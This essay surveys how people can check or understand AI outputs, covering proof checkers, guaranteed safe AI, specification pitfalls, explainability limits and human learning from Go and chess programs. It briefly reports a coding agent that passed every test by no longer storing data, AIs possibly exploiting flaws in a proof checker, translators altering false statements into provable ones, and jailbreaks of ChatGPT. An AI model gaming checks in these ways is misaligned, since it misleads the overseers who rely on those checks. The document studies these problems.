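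A longer proof takes longer to check, but the program that checks it doesn't have to be longer. An early landmark, the 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and AI systems now write proofs thousands of times longer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof. People then need to understand those lines, but can ignore the proof and the system that wrote it.

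The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. He argues that it wouldn't matter if the AI produced nonsense along the way, because the proof checker would reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again.

The checker could itself contain a mistake. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people who discuss new proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, now consider whether an AI has exploited a flaw in its core. This risk is real, but flaws are much easier to find in a small program that many people use and attack than in a million-line proof. Ammann also cites some evidence from outside mathematics that formal verification works. In an American military research programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems,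 including a crewed helicopter, and the formally verified components withstood the attacks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance from programs to AI systems' effects on the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

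One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a poison, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound, but the AI that designs the sequences can remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reason for expecting this to work is that the rules of a domain are often simpler than skill in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much less complex than a program that plays chess well. People might therefore be able to understand a world model and a specification even where they cannot understand the system. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether this is possible has to be settled domain by domain.

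They rank proof above testing because the stakes are high. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to pass exceptionally strict certification, and in their view AI systems that could do comparable damage should meet at least the same standard. Tests can miss serious faults. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument against trial and error, but it also supports understanding, since engineers had to grasp the theory before they could calculate with it.

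Any guarantee is only as good as the world model behind it. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The true figure may be higher, but a flawless proof can still leave people with a weak guarantee. To strengthen the guarantee, someone has to find out where the model is wrong.

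The idea has since gained some official support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" in its research agenda. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since 2024. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 Ammann, the programme's director, thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely. AI had also advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application.

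Ammann expects human understanding to remain necessary even when results can be checked. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to understand and audit. The hope is that these will be far smaller than the artifacts they govern.

### The specification problem

The factoring example shows how a specification can go wrong. Someone who asked only for two whole numbers whose product is 8,633 would have to accept 1 and 8,633, a correct but useless answer, because the request didn't rule out 1.

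Software has the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every repeated number, and only the user can say which. Another program had to return the elements that two lists share, and its specification required every returned element to appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test.

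All of these requests were for familiar things. An open-ended system also makes things nobody has written a specification for, though how much this matters depends on what stays fixed. If a program keeps inventing Go strategies, people can still use the rules to determine who won, however original the strategies are. In mathematics the rules of proof stay fixed, but each theorem is a new statement, and people can't use a checker to determine whether it was worth proving.

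The difficulty is greatest when the system invents a new kind of thing. Imagine that the grid system starts paying households to let it drain their car batteries on winter evenings. Every hospital keeps its backup supply and the voltage stays steady, so the scheme passes the checks. One morning several thousand people, including some hospital nurses, can't drive to work. The checks missed this because the engineers wrote the specification before the scheme existed and had no reason to mention cars.

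Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems operate in more general and open-ended settings, and give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

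Checking can still be useful for open-ended systems despite this objection. A rule that no hospital may lose its backup supply applies to every design, including those nobody has imagined, but it doesn't help the drivers with empty batteries.

### Getting a specification that people can endorse

Defenders of checking reply that a person can understand a short statement without reading its long proof. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that, for every input x,

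decompress(compress(x)) = x.

Anyone who has used a compressed file can see why decompressing it should return the original. They can also see that this requirement is incomplete, because a program that left every file unchanged would meet it. A buyer who wants smaller files has to ask for that separately.

Short statements can still mislead. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes a standard theorem, that a continuous function f on a suitable set K (a closed interval, for example) reaches a maximum. Here is a correct formal version, followed by an incorrect one:

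- ∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K : f(y) ≤ f(x)
- ∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K : f(y) ≤ f(x)

In the correct version, a single point x does at least as well as every other point. The incorrect one lets x depend on y, so anyone can prove it by choosing x = y, and it has nothing to do with maxima. A proof assistant will accept a proof of either. To notice the difference, a reader has to know what the order of the symbols means, which is far less than they would need to know to follow a long proof.

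A statement may also depend on definitions and on a model of the machine, and Keles stresses that these need human review even when the proof doesn't. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proved properties instead. The advice makes sense for Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which presents proofs about 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes and similar failures for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled computer. A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing might still pass.

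When no short specification is enough, people might build one from parts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications that an AI assembles from components that people have audited individually. This makes the reading manageable, but safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. For example, two charging stations that each use less than 60% of a shared transformer's capacity can still overload it together. Somebody also has to specify how the parts interact.

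Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. They propose this to make guarantees more reliable, but it would also help with open-ended systems, because people could add a rule about car batteries before the next approval, provided they had noticed the problem.

AI can help with the drafting. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This approach is probably the most promising of the replies, because it asks users about results. The engineers might not follow the battery scheme, but they could easily say whether it is acceptable for 3,000 cars to be empty at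 eight in the morning. The tool would still have to find that case.

Leaving AI to write the whole specification works less well. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written requirement and a program that might be faulty, and asked for a formal specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and would have failed against a good specification. Some passed, either because the specification was too weak to catch the error or because the model had copied the error into it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

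Translating mathematics into formal language can fail in a similar way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) An AI translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The example comes from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), which found that models trained specially for translation often altered false statements so that they became provable. General-purpose models did this much less often, so better models may reduce the problem, but at present a person still needs to read the formal statement.

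### What a successful check leaves out

Even when the specification is good and every artifact passes, an observer who sees only the verdicts learns very little. If the loss measures how well they predict the next verdict, they soon predict it perfectly, and nothing is novel. If it measures how well they predict the next artifact, seeing another "accepted" doesn't improve their predictions, so nothing is learnable. Either way, the system is no longer open-ended for them, and they can't prepare for what it will make next.

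People who have checked a result without understanding it will also find it hard to extend. A programmer who understands why a library can't crash on a 63 MB file may see at once whether a 65 MB file is safe, while one who has only an accepted proof for files under 64 MB has to ask for another proof. Getting one may take little effort if a capable AI is available, so this objection is weaker than it used to be. It matters more when people don't know which extensions are worth asking for.

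The most serious gap is that checking results can't show people they have asked the wrong question. The grid engineers might request the cheapest control rules that keep every power line within its limit, and receive rules that are provably the cheapest. Someone who understood the rules might notice that most of the remaining cost comes from working around one old line, and that replacing it would save more than any change to the rules. If the engineers only checked the proof, they would find it correct, and the city would keep paying to work around the old line.

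## The view that machine output will exceed human understanding

A third group expects that studying a system's output, as the grid engineers could have done, will eventually stop helping. They think capable systems will produce results that even willing and well-funded people can't understand, whatever rules developers impose.

### Accurate explanations and simple ones

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for two limits on understanding the decisions of intelligent systems. Unexplainability means that for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no person can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He is writing about superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted domains, and accepts that a program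 for noughts and crosses is easy to explain.

His main example is a neural network that uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or refuse the loan. An explanation that listed all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate, but it would amount to a copy of the network. Anyone could follow an explanation that named only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and those two alone might have led to the opposite decision.

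The strongest case against any design rule starts from this dilemma. If a developer forbids the grid system from releasing anything people can't follow, and the best control rule has no explanation that is both simple and accurate, the system must either discard that rule or release it with a simplified account. Discarding it means using a worse control rule, which Yampolskiy thinks may be unsafe. The simplified account leaves something out, and people who rely on it can't tell whether the missing part matters. The control rule might match the account in a million situations and depart from it in one where a hospital needs its backup supply.

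*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states the dilemma mathematically. Rao treats the AI system as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates it. K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, is the length of the shortest program that computes f. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for one would also compute the other, so K(g) would equal K(f). An explanation simpler than the system, with K(g) < K(f), must therefore be wrong about at least one input. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error at the same time.

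The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the conclusion suggests. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, not the size of the network, so a network with a billion weights that has learned to add has a very short exact explanation. The one input an explanation gets wrong may never come up. If capabilities are unrestricted, they also include computing random functions, which nobody needs explained. The proof does not show whether the functions people want are too complex for them to follow.

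Explaining one decision is also much easier than explaining a whole system. Suppose the mortgage network outputs a score that depends on d inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and that the score never changes faster than some rate L. By Rao's analysis, an explanation accurate to within δ everywhere can need on the order of (L/δ)ᵈ pieces. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 100 pieces for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Within a distance of δ/L of a single applicant, one number is accurate enough. (Rao claims that larger neighbourhoods are also simple to explain, but the proof doesn't count the storage needed for a value for each part of the neighbourhood.) A bank could therefore truthfully tell an applicant that slightly more income would have changed the decision, even if nobody could summarise the network. Grid engineers need more, because they also care about situations that haven't happened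 yet.

Yampolskiy's other arguments are less convincing. He treats explanations as proofs and cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. But the theorem limits machines as well as people, so it can't show that a machine will have a proof people can't follow. He also expects that nobody could understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. IQ scores rank people against one another, though, and don't measure the difficulty of concepts.

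His comparison with children is better. Parents give a five-year-old a simplified story about where babies come from, and a superintelligence might have to simplify things for adults in the same way. However, most five-year-olds can follow the full account ten years later, because they lacked only time and background knowledge.

### Counting strings

Yampolskiy also treats explanation as a form of lossless compression, because a useful explanation has to be shorter than a copy of the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. Most strings can't be compressed much, by a simple counting argument.

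There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. To shorten one by 10 or more bits, somebody needs a description of at most n − 10 bits. The number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

An n-bit string has 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 possible binary descriptions that are at least 10 bits shorter than it. Even if each description produced a different n-bit string, they would cover less than 2ⁿ⁻⁹/2ⁿ = 1/512 of the strings. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings and 2,047 such descriptions. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves the general version and identifies incompressible strings with random ones. The count doesn't depend on intelligence, so a machine can't shorten these strings either.

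But the count covers every possible string, and a useful system doesn't choose its outputs uniformly at random. The number 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a tower of five 2s, has 65,537 binary digits but takes only a few symbols to write. Although almost no other string of that length has so short a description, people rarely want those other strings.

The answer to any short question with a reliable test is compressible in the sense the counting argument uses. Suppose a theorem takes 200 symbols to state, and its shortest proof runs to a million lines. That proof can still be described briefly as the first one, in order of length, that the proof assistant accepts for this statement. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that the results people ask for are incompressible.

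That description doesn't help anyone understand the proof, because unpacking it would require a computer to search through more candidates than it could ever try. People need short descriptions that they can unpack in a reasonable time, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long unpacking takes. Yampolskiy himself quotes an earlier paper's warning that it measures the amount of information and "not the complexity to understand them".

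Understanding doesn't require lossless compression either. Kepler's laws don't reproduce the errors in the observations he worked from, and astronomers don't want them to.

### How compressible is mathematics?

Mathematics offers a more realistic test, because researchers can examine the proofs that people and machines produce. *Compression is all you need* (2026) distinguishes formal mathematics, meaning every possible deduction, from human mathematics, the part that people find or would appreciate if an AI found it. It argues that human mathematics is the part that nested definitions can compress, and it tests its models of this on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Nested definitions can compress a lot because their effect multiplies. If each of 30 definitions uses the previous one twice, the last still fits on one line but stands for about a billion copies of the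 starting symbol.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even agents a billion times faster than people would have to keep to compressible paths, because they, like people, couldn't handle a proof with a googol steps. At a billion steps a second, such a proof would take 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The paper recommends that AI agents look for compressible areas of mathematics because these are most likely to be fruitful and explicable. If that is right, machines would benefit from working in areas people can understand, even if human understanding weren't the goal.

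However, machines can still handle far more than people can read. A proof of ten billion steps that could not be compressed would take the same machine ten seconds, while a person reading one step a second without sleeping would need more than 300 years.

The AI-written proofs studied so far don't seem to be of this kind. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much shorter a proof could be if its author proved each repeated piece once, as a lemma, and then cited it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the available compression, and human research code achieves 61%. AI-written proofs have two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's, partly because they are longer, and they leave much of it unused, so they are longer than they need to be. The measure captures only repetition, so it can't show whether a proof would be easy to understand once the repetition was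 removed.

### Truths that a mind can't reach

Even a short result could also be beyond human understanding. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, but presumably can't grasp the idea of an electron. Human minds are also products of biology, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to grasp everything.

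McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container has a higher pressure when hotter, but it could never form the idea of the molecules that explain this. The physical world would puzzle it permanently, though the explanation is ordinary. McGinn thinks people are in the same position towards consciousness. They know conscious states through introspection and the brain through perception, but neither reveals what links the two, and he argues that people have no other source for the concepts they would need.

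McGinn thinks the difficulty comes from the type of problem, not its size. The true theory of consciousness may be simpler than theories people already understand, and he doesn't think greater general intelligence alone would let people understand it. This makes closure harder for a developer to deal with than length. A limit on the length or complexity of outputs would let through a short result that people could never understand, while a rule requiring people to pass a test on the result would exclude it, however valuable it was.

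In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply that having a true theory is different from grasping it intuitively. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately, although the idea that a particle can be in two places at once defies common sense. McGinn's evidence that people find consciousness baffling may show that they can't grasp the answer intuitively, but not that they can't find and use it. To establish cognitive closure, he would have to show that all possible future science will fail.

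This reply fits the formal definition of learnability well, since the definition requires only better predictions, and physicists predict the behavior of particles very accurately. It is less reassuring for an overseer who needs to know why a design works. Vlerick and Boudry also acknowledge that they haven't shown that human minds can grasp everything.

AI could provide better evidence about closure. Nobody has the true theory of consciousness, so nobody can try to teach it. If a system produced a theory that passed every test, people could study it with the system's help, and repeated failure to understand it would count as evidence of closure. It would still be hard to rule out bad teaching as the cause.

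### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that human understanding has such a limit and claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he makes this claim. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

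Deutsch answers that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have with pencil and paper for centuries. If Rees means that they lack something else, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch likens to an appeal to the supernatural.

Yampolskiy points out that the simplest machines in computing theory can't recognise languages with nested brackets, and suggests that people stand in a similar relation to superintelligence. But people can overcome this particular barrier with a pencil. Few could check in their heads whether an expression with brackets nested fifty deep is properly closed, because human short-term memory holds only about seven items. With a pencil, they can keep a tally, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The brackets are properly closed if the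 tally never drops below zero and ends at zero.

Deutsch gave a fuller version in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a brain can run any program that its speed and memory allow, and that people can add to both with the same technology that makes a machine faster. If some concept required a special part of the brain, that part would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do its job. Hughes and colleagues borrow Deutsch's term "universal explainer" for an interpretability tool that could keep up with an open-ended system, but if Deutsch is right, people already fit that description.

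The second part of Deutsch's answer is weaker. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't learn it, and McGinn likewise holds that the theories people can't grasp are natural. Deutsch needs the further claim that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't. One commenter in the online discussion objects that this is hard to test, since people couldn't think of a concept beyond them and could at most notice that they were confused.

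A more practical objection is that memory and speed limit what a person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. If a design took 100,000 hours to understand, no individual could manage it, even if every step were easy. Patel doubts that human memory and speed can be expanded as easily as Deutsch supposes. Tools don't always help with understanding, either. The tally of brackets shows that an expression is well formed but not what it means.

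The number of hours isn't fixed, however. Students now learn in a year or two the calculus that some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century took decades to develop. Whether teaching could shorten the study of machine-made designs as much will depend on how compressible they are.

Yampolskiy and Deutsch disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yampolskiy writes that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if they could with infinite time. He is describing people without enhancements, whereas Deutsch assumes that people can have them. Neither claim settles whether people would get enough extra memory and speed before they had to oversee such systems.

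### Never, not in time, or not at anyone's expense

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that people can never understand some outputs, that they can't understand them in the time available, and that they won't because nobody is paid to try. Vlerick and Boudry make a similar distinction when they exclude from cognitive closure anything that stays unknown for lack of time, interest or resources. The grid system could produce rules of all three kinds, and a learnability constraint would affect each kind differently.

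| Why nobody understands the rule | Example | Effect of a learnability constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever can | It rests on a concept that no human mind can form | The city loses the rule for good |
| Nobody can in time | It takes 100,000 hours of study, and the city needs it next year | The city waits, or uses a simpler rule meanwhile |
| Nobody is paid to | Six engineers could work it out in a month, but the city won't hire them | Somebody has to pay for the month |

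McGinn's argument, if it worked, would show that people can never understand certain truths. The counting argument shows that there are arbitrary strings nobody can summarise, but not that any of them are worth having. Human understanding may therefore have permanent limits, but neither argument shows that these limits affect the results people want from AI.

If they did, a learnability constraint would have a drawback that no amount of teaching could reduce. Yampolskiy advises against making a system stick to decisions it can explain, because they may not be the best ones. But he warns that people who get used to unexplained answers wouldn't notice if an AI began to give wrong or manipulative ones. That risk is a good reason to accept somewhat worse decisions, at least where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

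The claim about time has much better support. It assumes only that lives are finite and that some outputs remain long even after every attempt to compress them. Design rules may still be useful, but they have to specify who must understand an output, with what tools and by when. For example, a design that fifty specialists could learn in five years would pass a rule that allowed for that but fail one that gave a single engineer a week. More designs would pass if the explanations were better or the system were slowed down. But if each new design depends on all the earlier ones and nobody finds a shorter route, the study required will eventually exceed a working life.

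In his interview, Deutsch illustrates how a lack of motivation can prevent understanding. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing about his brain prevents it, but he will never want it enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel doubts that motivation explains so much, and points out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. Deutsch's example may fit organisations better than individuals, because a company with a working proof or design may have little reason to pay people to study it.

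If money is the obstacle, that is a reason for a learnability constraint, because a developer who can't release a design until engineers pass a test on it has to pay to hire and train those engineers. The three cases can look the same from outside because nobody understands the design in any of them. A developer who calls a design incomprehensible should therefore have to report how many people tried to learn it, for how long and with what help.

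## What people have learned from superhuman Go and chess programs

Go and chess are a good test of whether people can learn from a system that surpasses them. Small advantages matter to professional players, so they had a strong reason to study the programs that began beating them. If they failed to learn, lack of effort would be an unlikely explanation. Game records also list every move, so researchers can compare how people played before and after the programs surpassed them.

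### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Win rates can't show whether professional players improved afterwards, because professionals mostly play one another. If they all improve equally, each still wins as often as before. Measuring the improvement requires an independent way to judge how well they play.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), a study led by Minkyu Shin, used the superhuman Go program KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers compared the player's estimated chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. For example, if KataGo's move would give Black a 54% chance and Black's own move gives 51%, the decision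 falls short by 3 percentage points. The researchers also recorded which moves were novel, meaning that they had not appeared in earlier games.

Professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became better. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore, which may have improved their decisions.

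The evidence that novelty improved players' decisions is weaker than the study's title implies. Novelty and decision quality rose over the same period, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Players may simply have copied the programs' moves, and a copied move still counts as novel the first time a professional plays it.

Play can also become more novel and less varied at the same time, because a move that is new to the historical record may still be the one everybody plays this year. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity.

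A comparison of one profession before and after 2016 can't establish that AI caused the improvement, because anything else that changed in those years, such as how young players train, could have contributed. When KataGo is used to rate the moves, a player who copies the style of AI programs will also score well, even where the difference hardly matters in a game between two people. KataGo's estimates assume very strong play afterwards, but a person who copies its move may not know how to follow it up.

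Differences between players make it more plausible that AI improved human play. In their 2023 draft, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues analysed 749,190 professional Go moves from around the time a superhuman program became public. Players made fewer and smaller errors, and their moves agreed more often with the program's suggestions. Younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more, which a general rise in standards wouldn't obviously explain.

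The improvement was greatest early in the game. Choi and colleagues describe this as the stage with the most uncertainty, but it is also when positions repeat most from one game to the next. Players could have improved a lot by memorising the program's openings, without learning anything that would help them in an unfamiliar position.

### Seeing a move and seeing the alternatives

Go players gained access to AI in two stages, and comparing them gives some evidence of what helped. AlphaGo and its later versions showed people only the moves they played, so professionals had to guess their purpose. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, also showed other candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each, and its predicted continuation of the game.

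Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the gap between these dates to compare learning from moves with learning from what they call the program's reasoning. Their data cover 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move k, they calculated

Δₖ = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the player's move),

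where V is the AI's estimate of the player's chance of winning. A gap of zero means that the player did as well as the AI would have done. The average gap was 3.52 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the total.

The gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after the release of Leela Zero. Nearly all of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, professionals did no better than before AlphaGo, though they had plenty of room to improve. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and too varied between matches, for players to learn lessons they can apply in other games.

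South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group, because male players had no access to AI programs during their 18 to 24 months of service. After Leela Zero appeared, players with access improved significantly and those without it did not. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than a before-and-after comparison would be, but military service also cut players off from much of the rest of the Go world, so access to AI may not explain the whole difference.

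It is also unclear whether players improved because they could see the program's reasoning. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that an open-source program gave players direct access, which let them study positions on a massive scale. Soldiers had neither the displays nor the practice, so the military comparison can't separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by giving two groups the same program and hiding the win estimates and continuations from one group. Another complication is that Shin and colleagues scored the moves with Leela Zero, the same program many of the players had learned from.

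"Reasoning" also overstates what Leela Zero displayed, which was a list of alternative moves with a number beside each. Players can see from the numbers that one move is better than another, but they still have to work out why. Professionals apparently still find this hard. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Kim, 2026) quotes a leading player who learns from AI less by thinking through each move than by "developing a gut feeling". Another person in the article says top players haven't yet deduced the general principles behind AI moves. Their predictions of good moves have improved more than their understanding, which the formal definition of learnability allows.

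### Looking for unknown ideas inside AlphaZero

Go players had to find the lessons in the programs' moves for themselves. In chess, researchers tried to extract ideas from inside a program and teach them directly. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

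AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search plays out possible continuations and settles on a preferred line. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, represented by a vector v. They look for a v that scores the positions in the preferred line higher than those in a rejected line:

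minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, favours a vector with few non-zero entries, so that it captures one idea and little else. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require some positive difference.)

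A toy network with three activations and invented numbers shows how this works. The preferred line must score at least 1 higher at each step.

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 2) |

From the first step alone, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0, −½), which means that the third activation should be low. This fails at the second step, where the third activation is 2 in both lines. The smallest vector that works for both steps is (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation. More comparisons leave fewer candidate vectors, so Schut and colleagues contrast each preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points. The real layers they searched have 16,384 activations each.

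They applied the method only to positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 points higher on Elo, the chess rating scale, which is a large gap at that level. Any idea that explains such a difference in moves was probably learned late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

### Two filters

Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching, because some represented familiar ideas and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first removed the vectors they couldn't teach to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept being taught. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained another copy of the student on random positions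 from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much any lesson from a stronger player would help.

Students trained on a concept improved much more than those trained on random positions. In 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and calculated the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from each set of directions separately, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error regardless of how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts passed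 both filters.

Neither filter guarantees what its name suggests. A concept might be absent from a sample of human games even though some players know it. And an early version of AlphaZero learns differently from a person, so a concept that it picks up easily may still baffle a grandmaster. (A program trained to imitate human players might be a closer substitute.)

### Teaching four grandmasters

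Schut and colleagues then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. For each concept, they found positions where its vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and used AlphaZero's move as the solution. The students were four of the world's best players. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

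Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
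| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

To answer correctly, the players had to choose AlphaZero's move in a new position, which is a form of forward simulation. Their success rate nearly doubled.

One of the concepts was to provoke a weakness. In the first puzzle, a player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it further along the diagonal, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The player solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept and two of the next four.

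Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but not in a later one, where the player rejected a pawn advance because Black could try to keep the extra material. Across the 13 concepts in the test, the players improved on 8, did the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

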